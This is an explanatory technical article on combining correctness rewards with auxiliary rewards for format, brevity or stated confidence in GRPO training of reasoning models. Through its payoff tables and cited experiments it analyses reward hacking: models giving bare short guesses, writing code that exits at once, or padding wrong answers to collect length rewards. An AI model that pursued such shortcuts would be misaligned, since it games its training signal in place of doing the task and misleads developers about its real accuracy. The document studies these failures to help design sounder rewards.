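# Combining auxiliary rewards with correctness in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

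## Correctness rewards, auxiliary rewards and group-based training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before answering. The main score is usually a correctness reward (C), which is 1 if a checker finds the final answer right and 0 if it doesn't. Many developers add auxiliary rewards (A) for other properties they want, such as a fixed layout or a short answer. The training algorithm needs a single number for each answer, so the developer must choose a rule for combining C and A. Some rules let a model earn reward without solving the problem.

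### Training on a checkable answer

The checker can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 and a precursor, R1-Zero. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The checker scored multiple-choice science questions by the chosen option and programming problems by running the code against tests. None of these checks assessed the reasoning. In each training step, the model samples several answers to a problem, the checker scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring answers more probable.

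"Better-scoring" is relative to the other answers to the same problem. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average score of the sampled answers instead. The answers sampled for one problem form a group, and each gets an advantage:

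advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group and std is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, a negative one less likely. (The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model.)

Take a group of four answers, one right and three wrong, with a correctness reward only. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If two of the four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and nobody learns anything from that problem. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. That changes the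 sizes a little and never the signs.)

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making advantages larger when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question for R1. In a group of that size, a single right answer gets an advantage of 3.87, but if eight answers are right, each gets an advantage of 1. Some later variants of GRPO omit the division, but *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) still starts from the original formula and the same 0-or-1 reward.

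The procedure can only promote answers that the model samples. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many sampled answers, but it did not raise pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The researchers interpret this as training making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, rather than adding new ability. A failed group, one with no correct answers, is the difficult case for choosing a reward rule because the correctness reward has no answer to promote.

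### Why developers add other rewards

A correctness reward depends only on the final answer, but developers also care about other things, such as format. A checker has to find the answer before it can grade it, so DeepSeek required mathematics answers in a specified form, for example inside a box. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags, so that people could tell it apart from the answer and study it.

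DeepSeek's R1-Zero would mix English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency fell over training without this reward and held steady with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek knowingly accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

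Brevity matters because every token (a word or part of one) takes computing time, and R1-Zero's answers grew throughout training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, lists accuracy, format and length rewards as the usual rule-based kinds. Some developers reward a target length and others reward shortness. According to the survey, a correct answer typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0 or −1, with the same scale for format. How developers combine the rewards starts to matter when they add one for length. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a paper on stopping models from overthinking, argues that a length reward on wrong answers sends conflicting signals, since a short wrong answer and a long right one can then earn about the same reward.

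The most ambitious auxiliary reward scores the quality of each reasoning step. GRPO with a final-answer reward gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a response reaches the right answer despite a bad step, training reinforces the bad step too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a second model that scores each step, on the grounds that a single reward at the end may be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics. In its comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the step-level version did better than the final-answer version. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a newer argument for scoring steps. It studies models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. The researchers conjecture that training on final answers encourages this, because the reward is the same for a derived answer and one found by search.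 They leave the training experiment that would test this to future work.

According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual way to combine rewards is to add them and run GRPO on the total.

### The example of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, is the standard historical example of that practice. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. If the format reward is also worth 1 point, as in the typical setup the survey describes, a wrong answer inside the proper tags earns 1 point, the same as a right answer without them.

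Despite this apparent problem, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The training likely worked because tags are easy to produce and don't detract from the reasoning, so practically every answer in a group soon has them. A bonus that every answer receives raises the mean by the same amount and drops out of the advantage. If all four answers in the earlier example get a format point, the rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1, but the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58.

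A brevity reward may not cancel out in this way. Short answers leave less room for reasoning, so the answers that earn the bonus may not be the correct ones.

### Four outcomes, and the one that causes trouble

An answer can be right or wrong, and an auxiliary property can be present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show three of them with answers to a single problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a correctness reward and a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The problem asks for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4.

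| | Property present (A = 1) | Property absent (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer (C = 1)** | Joint success: "4", with short working | Correctness-only success: "4", in 205 tokens |
| **Wrong answer (C = 0)** | Auxiliary-only success: "1", in 8 tokens | Failure on both: wrong and long |

The 205-token answer came from a model trained on correctness alone. The answer that was both correct and short came from a model that received the brevity reward only when its answer was correct. The 8-token answer came from a model trained on the sum of the two rewards. It contains only a boxed 1, with no working.

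Auxiliary-only success needs watching because it is usually much easier to achieve than a right answer. Li and colleagues point out that solving a mathematics problem takes successful reasoning, while almost any model can write a short response. In the same way, they saw a model rewarded for fast code learn to write programs that exit immediately without computing anything.

A single response that earns only the auxiliary reward does little harm. A behavior that reliably earns high total reward this way, on every problem and without solving the task, is more harmful. Such a behavior is an independent optimum. Examples include putting a bare guess in a box and writing a program that exits immediately.

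Some rules for combining rewards can give a model an incentive to produce wrong answers that have the property. The candidate rules include weighted sums, bonuses given only to correct answers, products, all-or-nothing rules and weights that change during training. A useful first test is to compare the rewards in the two cells in the bottom row of the table. If they are equal, a model that is going to be wrong anyway gains nothing by giving a short answer. If the reward in the left cell is higher, the model has an incentive to make its wrong answers short, and the strength of that incentive has to be determined.

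### What it means for correctness to stay dominant

Developers generally want correctness to stay dominant over the additions. That phrase can mean several things, and it helps to name them:

- **Ranking:** every right answer to a problem earns more than every wrong answer.
- **Optimum:** the policy with the highest expected total reward is also the most accurate policy available. (A policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities over possible answers.)
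- **Training:** the updates actually move the model toward accuracy, starting from where it is now.

Ranking is the easiest to check because it only requires comparing the payoffs. *Think When You Need* (2025), which proposes a reward for shortening reasoning, explicitly assumes that the lowest reward for any correct response exceeds the highest reward for any incorrect one. A reward that adds one point for correctness and half a point for brevity meets this condition, because correct responses earn 1.5 or 1 and incorrect ones earn 0.5 or 0.

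Maximizing that same sum can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the model can answer a hard problem either by working at length, which is right 40% of the time and never short, or by guessing, which is right 10% of the time and always short. Working gets an average reward of 0.4 and guessing gets 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so guessing is the better policy even though every right answer outranks every wrong one. The ranking applies to finished answers, but the model has to choose between ways of answering whose results are uncertain. The ranking would be enough if the model could produce a short right answer at will.

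Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. If they value brevity as much as half a correct answer, the guesses are a good result. Li and colleagues account for this by defining multi-reward hacking in terms of both the combined reward and a true reward that is not used in training. Hacking occurs if, for every policy that maximizes the combined reward, another policy scores lower on the combined reward but higher on the true one. The guessing example meets this definition if the true reward is accuracy.

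A reward can also fail the ranking test even though its best policy gives right answers. With equal weights, R1-Zero's reward fails the test because a wrong answer with tags ties with a right answer without them. But using tags doesn't interfere with answering correctly, so the best policy is still to give right answers inside tags.

Training is the hardest of the three to guarantee, and an early rise in accuracy is weak evidence that it will end well. Li and colleagues simulated a learner that could give up, take a shortcut or make a real attempt. Giving up earned nothing. The shortcut always showed the auxiliary property but was right only 10% of the time, while a real attempt was right 91% of the time and showed the property 10% of the time. Simply adding the two rewards gave the shortcut an average of 1.10 and the attempt 1.01. The learner began by giving up 50% of the time, attempting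 45% of the time and taking the shortcut 5% of the time. At first, real attempts became more common and accuracy rose, because giving up kept the average reward low and attempts scored well above it. As the learner stopped giving up, the shortcut's slightly higher reward led it to switch to the shortcut.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward can rank every pair of answers correctly and still improve a model arbitrarily slowly. The speed depends on the variance of the reward over the answers the model is likely to give. When this variance is low, the updates are tiny, and the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. They studied reward models built from human preferences and a basic form of the update, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division corrects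 for rewards that are merely on a small scale, but it can't help when the model almost never samples a right answer. If every answer in a group is wrong, any difference in total reward has to come from the auxiliary term.

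## Theory: what each way of combining rewards pays for a wrong answer

When correctness and the auxiliary reward are both yes-or-no, a combination rule assigns one number to each of the four possible outcomes. The common rules differ most in the two outcomes where the answer is wrong. In this section, the auxiliary property is brevity unless stated otherwise, λ is its weight, and a "long" answer is one that isn't brief.

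### Payoffs for the four outcomes

The additive combination, C + λA, adds λ to the reward for a brief answer whether or not the answer is right. A right answer scores 1 + λ if it is brief and 1 if it is long, and a wrong answer scores λ if it is brief and 0 if it is long. A bonus for long answers can have the same structure. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward that always scores right responses above wrong ones, but within each group scores longer responses higher. It also reports that models can exploit length-biased rewards.

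A correctness gate changes the formula to C(1 + λA). Right answers receive the same reward as before, and every wrong answer receives 0. Li, Woo and colleagues also divide the result by 1 + λ, so the maximum reward is 1. This scaling doesn't change which policy is best.

Some developers penalize long right answers instead of giving short ones a bonus. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses the reward C(1 − α·f), where f rises from 0 to 1 with length and 0 ≤ α < 1. A wrong answer gets nothing, and a right answer always keeps some of its reward because α is below 1. If f were 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones, this would be the gate in different units, with 1 − α in place of 1/(1 + λ). Instead, f changes gradually, based on how an answer's length compares with the average for right answers to the same problem. It is 0.73 for an answer one standard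 deviation longer than average and 0.27 for one that is one standard deviation shorter.

LC-R1, the method in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives each right answer a bonus of α(1 − its length / the length of the longest right answer in the group). The longest right answer and all wrong answers get no bonus. LC-R1 also adds a format reward that doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer with its reasoning inside the proper tags still gets 1. It makes sense to ask about each auxiliary term separately, because a single reward can gate one term on correctness but not another.

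The AND rule gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is both correct and brief, and 0 to any other answer, so a long correct answer gets the same reward as a wrong one.

Making format a prerequisite often amounts to an AND rule too, because a right answer that the checker can't find scores the same as a wrong one. Some developers score unreadable answers even lower. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Geo-R1, a model trained to match a street-level panorama to one of several satellite images. Its accuracy score is +1 for the right image, −0.8 for a wrong one and −1 for a missing or malformed choice. With five images, a blind guess averages −0.44, so guessing scores better than leaving the answer out. Xu, Yu and colleagues chose this deliberately to discourage refusals. A readable wrong answer scores only 0.2 more than an unreadable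 one, while a right answer scores another 1.8 on top of that.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) introduce GR3, which multiplies the task reward R by a factor S that shrinks as the answer gets longer. They show in an appendix that when R can only be 0 or 1, the product is another version of the gate.

Li, Lou and colleagues also give a formula for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose reward is partially gated. The length term falls steadily from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. Right answers receive the whole term, but wrong answers receive it only when it is negative, so a wrong answer can never earn more than 0. A wrong answer loses λ/2 if it is the longest in the group. Shorter wrong answers lose less, and those at or below the midpoint between the shortest and longest lengths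 lose nothing. In their discussion, they call this rule ungated, although their own formula withholds the positive length term from wrong answers.

| Rule | Right, property present | Right, property absent | Wrong, property present | Wrong, property absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, C + λA | 1 + λ | 1 | λ | 0 |
| Gate, C(1 + λA) | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on right answers only | 1 | 1 − α | 0 | 0 |
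| AND rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format prerequisite, with Geo-R1's accuracy scores | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Product, R·S, with R = 0 or 1 | larger S | smaller S | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 (shortest against longest answer) | 1 + λ/2 | 1 − λ/2 | 0 | −λ/2 |

### When guessing earns more than careful work

Suppose a model can follow either a careful policy, whose answers are right 60% of the time and never brief, or a guessing policy, whose answers are right 10% of the time and always brief.

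Under addition, careful work averages a reward of 0.6 and guessing averages 0.1 + λ, so guessing scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5. Under the gate, guessing gets the bonus only on the 10% of answers that are right, so it averages 0.1(1 + λ) and scores higher only if λ exceeds 5. Under the AND rule, careful work averages 0 because it is never brief, while guessing averages 0.1, and there is no weight to adjust that could change this.

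On a harder problem, careful work might be right only 15% of the time, while guessing is still right 10% of the time. The threshold then drops to 0.05 for addition and to 0.5 for the gate, and a developer could easily choose a weight of 0.5.

| Rule | 60% against 10% | 15% against 10% | Accuracy p, never brief, against accuracy q, always brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | λ > 0.5 | λ > 0.05 | λ > p − q |
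| Kimi k1.5 | λ > 0.91 | λ > 0.09 | λ > 2(p − q)/(1 + q) |
| Gate | λ > 5 | λ > 0.5 | λ > p/q − 1 |
| Penalty on right answers only | α > 0.83 | α > 0.33 | α > 1 − q/p |
| AND rule | always | always | whenever q > 0 |

(The Kimi row assumes that careful answers are always the longest in their group and guesses always the shortest. The penalty row uses the full range of f from 0 to 1.)

Whether guessing earns more reward than careful work depends on the difference between their accuracies under addition, and on the ratio under the gate. On hard problems both accuracies are low, so the difference is small even if careful work is several times as accurate. If careful work is right 3% of the time and guessing 1%, guessing earns more under addition at any weight above 0.02, but under the gate only at weights above 2. Kimi's partial gate behaves much more like addition than like a full gate, because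 it still penalizes careful work for its length whenever the answer is wrong.

As before, ranking every right answer above every wrong one doesn't prevent any of this. Under addition, any λ below 1 guarantees that ranking, yet at λ = 0.7 guessing gets an average reward of 0.8, while careful work gets 0.6.

Real policies are seldom always brief or never brief. In general, guessing wins under addition if

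λ × (how much more often guessing is brief) > (how much more often careful work is right).

Under the gate, the left side counts only answers that are both right and brief:

λ × (how much more often guessing is right and brief) > (how much more often careful work is right).

Under the AND rule, the policy that is more often both right and brief earns more reward, whatever its overall accuracy. The rule is harmless when the auxiliary reward is for something like tags, because careful answers can include them too.

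Li, Woo and colleagues prove that their gate favors real attempts at any positive weight. Their model assumes that the shortcut and the real attempt are equally likely to be both right and brief. This makes the left side of the second condition zero, so no λ is large enough to make the shortcut win. The assumption fails in the guessing example, where careful work is never brief, so the gate does have a threshold there. If the rewards are added instead, their simulated learner (91% accuracy and 10% brevity for real attempts, 10% and 100% for the shortcut) gives a threshold of 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. They used a weight of 1, which is above that threshold, so the shortcut earns more.

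The same algebra limits how much accuracy the highest-reward policy can give up. Let P be the accuracy of the most accurate policy available. Under addition, brevity can raise the reward by at most λ, so the highest-reward policy is right at least P − λ of the time. Under the gate, a policy's reward is at most 1 + λ times its accuracy, so the highest-reward policy is right at least P/(1 + λ) of the time. With λ = 0.5 and P = 0.9, its accuracy is at least 40% under addition and 60% under the gate. With P = 0.3, the minimum is 20% under the gate and zero under addition. A policy that is never right can therefore have the highest reward under addition, but under the gate its reward is always lower than that of a policy that is sometimes right.

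Arora and Zanette prove something that sounds stronger, namely that the policy maximizing their reward is 100% accurate. They assume that every problem has a right answer the model could produce, and that the model can put any probability it likes on any response. The best policy is then to give the shortest right answer every time. But these assumptions take away the uncertainty that makes guessing attractive. Under them, an additive reward with λ below 1 would also produce perfect accuracy, so the result is no reason to prefer a gate to a sum. (The objective printed just before the proposition omits the correctness factor, and taken literally it would favor the shortest response, right or wrong. The proposition only makes sense for their original formula.)

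### Products and partial credit

The gates so far need a clear yes or no on correctness. Some tasks give partial credit, and a model that scores the quality of chat responses gives a continuous number. This is the case for which Li, Lou and colleagues designed GR3. Their factor is

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group),

with α = 0.33 in the mathematics experiments. A right answer of average length keeps 0.75 of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 0.60. In a group of mostly careful answers, a very short right guess earns nearly 1 and a typical careful right answer earns 0.75, which is about what a gate with λ = 0.33 would give.

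In a product, the value of brevity is proportional to the task reward. Shortening an answer that scores 0.1 gains a tenth of what the same cut gains on a perfect answer. Li, Lou and colleagues make this precise by looking at how far an answer's total lies above or below the group mean. Write μ for the mean of a quantity within the group. For a sum, the deviation is

(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S),

and for a product it is

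R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, S).

Cov is the covariance, which is the same for every answer in the group. The length deviation, S − μ_S, has a fixed weight λ in the sum and a weight of R in the product. If every answer in the group scores R = 0, the product is zero for all of them, but the sum still favors the shortest ones.

However, a product doesn't always give better answers a higher reward. A very short answer with R = 0.8 receives nearly 0.8, while a perfect answer of average length receives only 0.75. A product ranks right answers above wrong ones only because wrong answers score exactly zero.

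A hard gate that applies the length penalty only above a quality threshold makes the reward drop abruptly at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25, an answer that scores 0.49 keeps 0.49, while one that scores 0.51 drops to 0.26. The model would then get more reward by scoring just below the threshold than just above it.

### Negative scores for wrong answers

Developers often score wrong answers −1 instead of 0. This doesn't change which policy is best when correctness is the only reward, because it only shifts and stretches the scale. But it can change which policy is best if correctness is multiplied by an auxiliary reward.

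With GR3's factor, a wrong answer of average length would earn −0.75 and one three times as long would earn −0.50. The longer answer gets a smaller factor, which moves its negative reward closer to zero, so the rule would reward the model for making wrong answers longer. The gate formula has the same problem. If C is −1, then C(1 + λA) gives a brief wrong answer −(1 + λ) and a long one only −1. Li, Lou and colleagues' description of their product as "naturally generalizing to arbitrary reward scales" is true only of scales that don't go below zero. Their analysis assumes R is between 0 and 1, and their chat experiments avoid the problem by first mapping the quality scores into that range.

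Another solution is to apply the factor to right answers only. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from JetBrains, reduces the reward for a right answer according to how many words like "wait" and "hmm" it contains, on tasks where such words don't belong in the output. The factor doesn't change a wrong answer's score, so it doesn't matter whether that score is positive or negative.

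*GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) applies a length factor to right answers and a flat penalty to wrong ones. A right answer receives exp(−αz), where α is 0.05 and z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average for right answers. It therefore receives 0.90 if it is two standard deviations longer than average and 1.11 if it is two shorter. A wrong answer receives −1 at any length, which avoids the sign problem.

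Zhang and Zuo also argue that the penalty deters guessing, because an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of roughly 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%. That threshold matters only if the model can instead do something that earns 0, such as declining to answer, and their formula has no such option. A guess with a 10% chance of being right averages −0.8, which is still better than a certain failure at −1. The penalty does make length matter less. Adding 1 to every reward and halving the result leaves the best policy unchanged. Wrong answers then earn 0, as in an ordinary gate, and the range of rewards for correct answers shrinks from between 0.90 and 1.11 to between 0.95 and 1.05.

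In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Yeo and colleagues deliberately make a wrong answer's score depend on its length. Their cosine reward follows a smooth curve between a score for zero length and a score for the maximum length. In one set of experiments, the score for a right answer fell from +2 at zero length to +1 at the maximum, while the score for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. This heavily penalizes guessing. A very short guess that is right 10% of the time averages about −8.8, while careful work near the maximum length that is right 60% of the time averages about 0.6. Even if length had no effect on accuracy, the shortest answers would average a higher score than the longest only for a model that was right more than 91% of the time.

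The drawback is that a wrong answer can gain almost ten points by getting longer, so a model that can't solve a problem does best to pad its answer until it is close to the limit. Going over the limit brings a 10-point penalty. Xu and colleagues use a milder version for Geo-R1, in which, before weighting, wrong answers go from −1 to 0 and right ones from 0 to +0.5 as the reasoning grows to 2,048 tokens. Up to that length, their formula still rewards padding, and more so for wrong answers than for right ones, although they write that giving wrong answers no positive bonus avoids an incentive to pad incorrect reasoning.

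### Potential-based shaping

There is a well-known theorem about when an extra reward is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discuss a simulated bicycle rider that received a reward for moving toward a goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. Their remedy is to give each state a number, called its potential, and to make the extra reward for a step equal to

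γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before the step),

where γ is the discount on later rewards, commonly 1 for language models. Riding in a circle then earns nothing, because the gains and losses cancel. They proved that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that for any other form there are environments in which the extra reward changes the best policy.

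For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Suppose the potential estimates progress toward a solution, starting at 0.1 and rising to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 over three reasoning steps. The steps receive rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. When the answer ends, the potential has to return to a fixed value, normally 0, which adds a reward of −0.9. The total is −0.1, as it would be for any other answer to that prompt.

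A bonus on a finished answer can't be potential-based, because it has to differ between answers to have any effect, and the theorem requires the total to be the same for all of them. Spreading the bonus over the steps, say by subtracting a thousandth of a point per token, doesn't help, because the total still depends on length. If a developer used a true potential-based reward with one total score per answer, it would add the same constant to every score in the group and cancel out of the advantages. Such a reward can only help algorithms that credit each step separately.

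### Lexicographic objectives

A developer who wants correctness to come first could build that priority into the objective. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study objectives with a strict order of priority. The learner first finds the policies with the highest expected value on the first objective, then picks among those by the second. With correctness first and brevity second, the learner would choose careful work in both versions of the guessing example, and brevity would matter only between equally accurate policies.

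This condition applies to policies, so ranking individual answers isn't enough to meet it. When the rewards are added, a small enough λ meets the condition for any finite list of policies. But λ must be smaller than every relevant accuracy gap divided by the corresponding gap in brevity, and those accuracy gaps can be tiny on hard problems.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the best policy's accuracy, which nobody knows during training, so in practice one has to estimate accuracy and allow some tolerance. With 16 samples from a policy that is right 15% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a single group can't reliably distinguish 15% from 10%. Averaging over many problems helps, but then a gain on easy problems can mask a loss on hard ones.

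### An exception: rewards for stated confidence

The case against sums has one important exception. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. The reward is

C − (q − C)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. It is not gated on correctness, so it applies to right and wrong answers alike. A wrong answer given with zero confidence avoids the penalty completely, which is a clear case of auxiliary-only success.

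Yet their theorem shows that this sum gives the right incentives. First, for an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the confidence is honest, meaning q = p. Second, among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The first part holds because the expected penalty, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The second holds because the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Careful work therefore earns 0.36 and guessing earns 0.01. On the harder problem, careful work still earns more, 0.0225 against 0.01.

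The exception works because a model can't increase its total reward by giving up accuracy for a smaller penalty. Once its stated confidence matches its probability of being right, the expected penalty depends only on that probability, and raising the probability always increases the expected correctness reward by more than it increases the penalty.

The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules, for which honest probabilities are always best. Not every member of the family can replace it. If correctness is worth w points and S(p, outcome) is the penalty for stating confidence p, the paper's condition is

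S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) < w,

along with a bound on the penalty. The left side is the extra penalty that a model with confidence p incurs if its answer turns out right instead of wrong. For a model with low confidence this is positive, because being right makes the low confidence look bad. The condition requires that being right never cost more in penalty than it earns in correctness. For the Brier score the left side is 1 − 2p, which is below 1 for every p above 0, so a weight of 1 is just enough.

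The logarithmic score fails the condition. Its penalty is −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong, and −log q grows without limit as q approaches 0. With w = 1 and honest confidence, an answer that is 60% likely to be right gets an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets exactly 0, which is more than the average for any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising w lowers this break-even point but never removes it, because the left side of the condition exceeds any fixed w for small enough p.

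The weight matters with a bounded rule too. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty and leaves the correctness reward at 1, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, then again has a higher expected reward than one with a 40% chance of being correct.

Even the correctly weighted version only weakly rewards improvement on hard problems. Raising the chance p of a correct answer from 1% to 2% increases the ordinary correctness reward by 0.01 on average, but increases p² by only 0.0003.

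## Theory: how group normalization cancels or amplifies reward weights

The thresholds in the previous section compare average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, as R1-Zero's format bonus did, doesn't change the advantages, and neither does multiplying every reward by a positive number. So if the weight λ multiplies everything that varies within a group, it cancels out, and a λ of 0.001 has the same effect on that group as a λ of 1.

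### One short answer among eight wrong ones

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard problem. All eight are wrong and one of them is brief. Under the additive combination, the brief answer earns λ and the others earn 0. The mean is λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the brief answer's advantage is

(λ − λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65,

and each long answer gets −0.38. Li, Woo and colleagues give the general formula. If K of the n answers in a failed group have the auxiliary property, each of those K gets √((n − K)/K), whatever the weight, as long as it is positive.

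If the developer had used no bonus and one of the eight answers had been correct, that answer would also have received an advantage of 2.65. So GRPO pushes the model toward the short wrong answer as strongly as it would push it toward a single correct answer.

In principle, a small enough weight would shrink the advantage, because programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) uses a constant of 10⁻⁶. With that value, λ would have to fall to about three millionths to halve the brief answer's advantage.

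A single right answer in the group makes the weight matter. In a group of one long right answer, one brief wrong answer and six long wrong ones, with λ = 0.1, the right answer gets an advantage of 2.63, the brief wrong answer gets −0.11 and the others get −0.42. The brief wrong answer rises above the group's mean only if λ exceeds 1/7. A developer who checked only groups like this one would conclude that 0.1 was safe.

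On hard problems such groups are the minority. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 66% of its groups, and at 1% the figure is 92%. In every failed group that contains both short and long answers, the bonus supplies the whole learning signal, however small its weight. The signal stops once all the answers are short, but by then the model has learned to give short wrong answers. This is probably why lowering the weight only delayed the collapse in one experiment by Li, Woo and colleagues on a small model.

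### Groups in which every answer is right

The same cancellation happens on easy problems, and a correctness gate doesn't prevent it. If all eight answers are correct and one is brief, the brief one gets a reward of 1 + λ and the rest get 1. The advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38, so longer correct answers become less likely. With a correctness reward alone, this group would have had no effect.

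Gwak and Ritter analyzed this case for their training method. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME without using the reference answers, and treated the most common of eight sampled answers as correct. A response received a reward of 1 if its answer matched and −1 if it didn't. They also adjusted the reward for matching responses by up to 0.05 in either direction, based on statistics such as the model's confidence in the words it generated.

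An agreeing response therefore always earned at least 0.95, and the adjustment could never reverse the ranking. But when all eight responses agreed, the adjustment was the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scaled it up until the advantages had a standard deviation of about 1. The answer they agreed on might also have been wrong. Gwak and Ritter point out that even random adjustments would produce advantages in these groups, so they included a run with random scores to check whether the extra variation alone could explain their gains.

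Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this case in GR3 by dropping groups in which every answer earns the maximum task reward.

Group normalization also cancels a gated bonus if every right answer in the group earns it. The right answers then all get 1 + λ and the wrong ones all get 0. Normalization removes the factor 1 + λ, so the advantages are the same as without a bonus. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this for a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct answer in a group by the same factor. The bonus changes the advantages only if some right answers earn more of it than others.

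### Removing the standard deviation

A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's mean and skipping the division. In the failed group above, the brief answer then gets 7λ/8 and the long ones get −λ/8, so the weight again has the effect the developer intended. With λ = 0.01, the brief answer gets 0.00875, which is 1% of the 0.875 that a lone right answer gets in a group trained on correctness alone.

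Li, Woo and colleagues show that the average update is then proportional to the ordinary gradient of the expected reward, so the previous section's comparisons of average rewards apply directly. In particular, when the rewards are added, guessing beats careful work once λ exceeds the gap in accuracy. In a failed group, the brief wrong answer is still the only one reinforced, and the model keeps moving toward it unless other groups contain enough right answers to outweigh these small updates.

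*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives further reasons to distrust dividing by the standard deviation. With two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. With more answers, the distortion varies irregularly with group size. The researchers studied a bonus for diverse answers, for which training settles on a balance between two answers. The division moved that balance by up to 0.19, and models trained from Qwen3.5-9B ended within 0.01 of the predicted values. The researchers left the division out of their own methods.

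It isn't a free improvement, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the division in a tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the required format.

### What a gate gives up

Under a correctness gate, all eight answers in the failed group earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. In groups with at least one right answer, all the wrong answers get the same negative advantage, regardless of length. A brief wrong answer can never get a positive advantage, because its reward of 0 is the lowest possible and so can't be above the group mean.

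Developers want a brevity reward to apply only to correct answers, but gating a format reward on correctness in the same way can slow learning. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and, independently, puts its answer in the required box 25% of the time. The checker credits only correct answers in the box, so 1.25% of the model's answers earn any reward, and about 10% of groups of eight contain such an answer. With the gate, every answer in the other 90% of groups earns zero, so the model learns nothing from them, not even to use the box.

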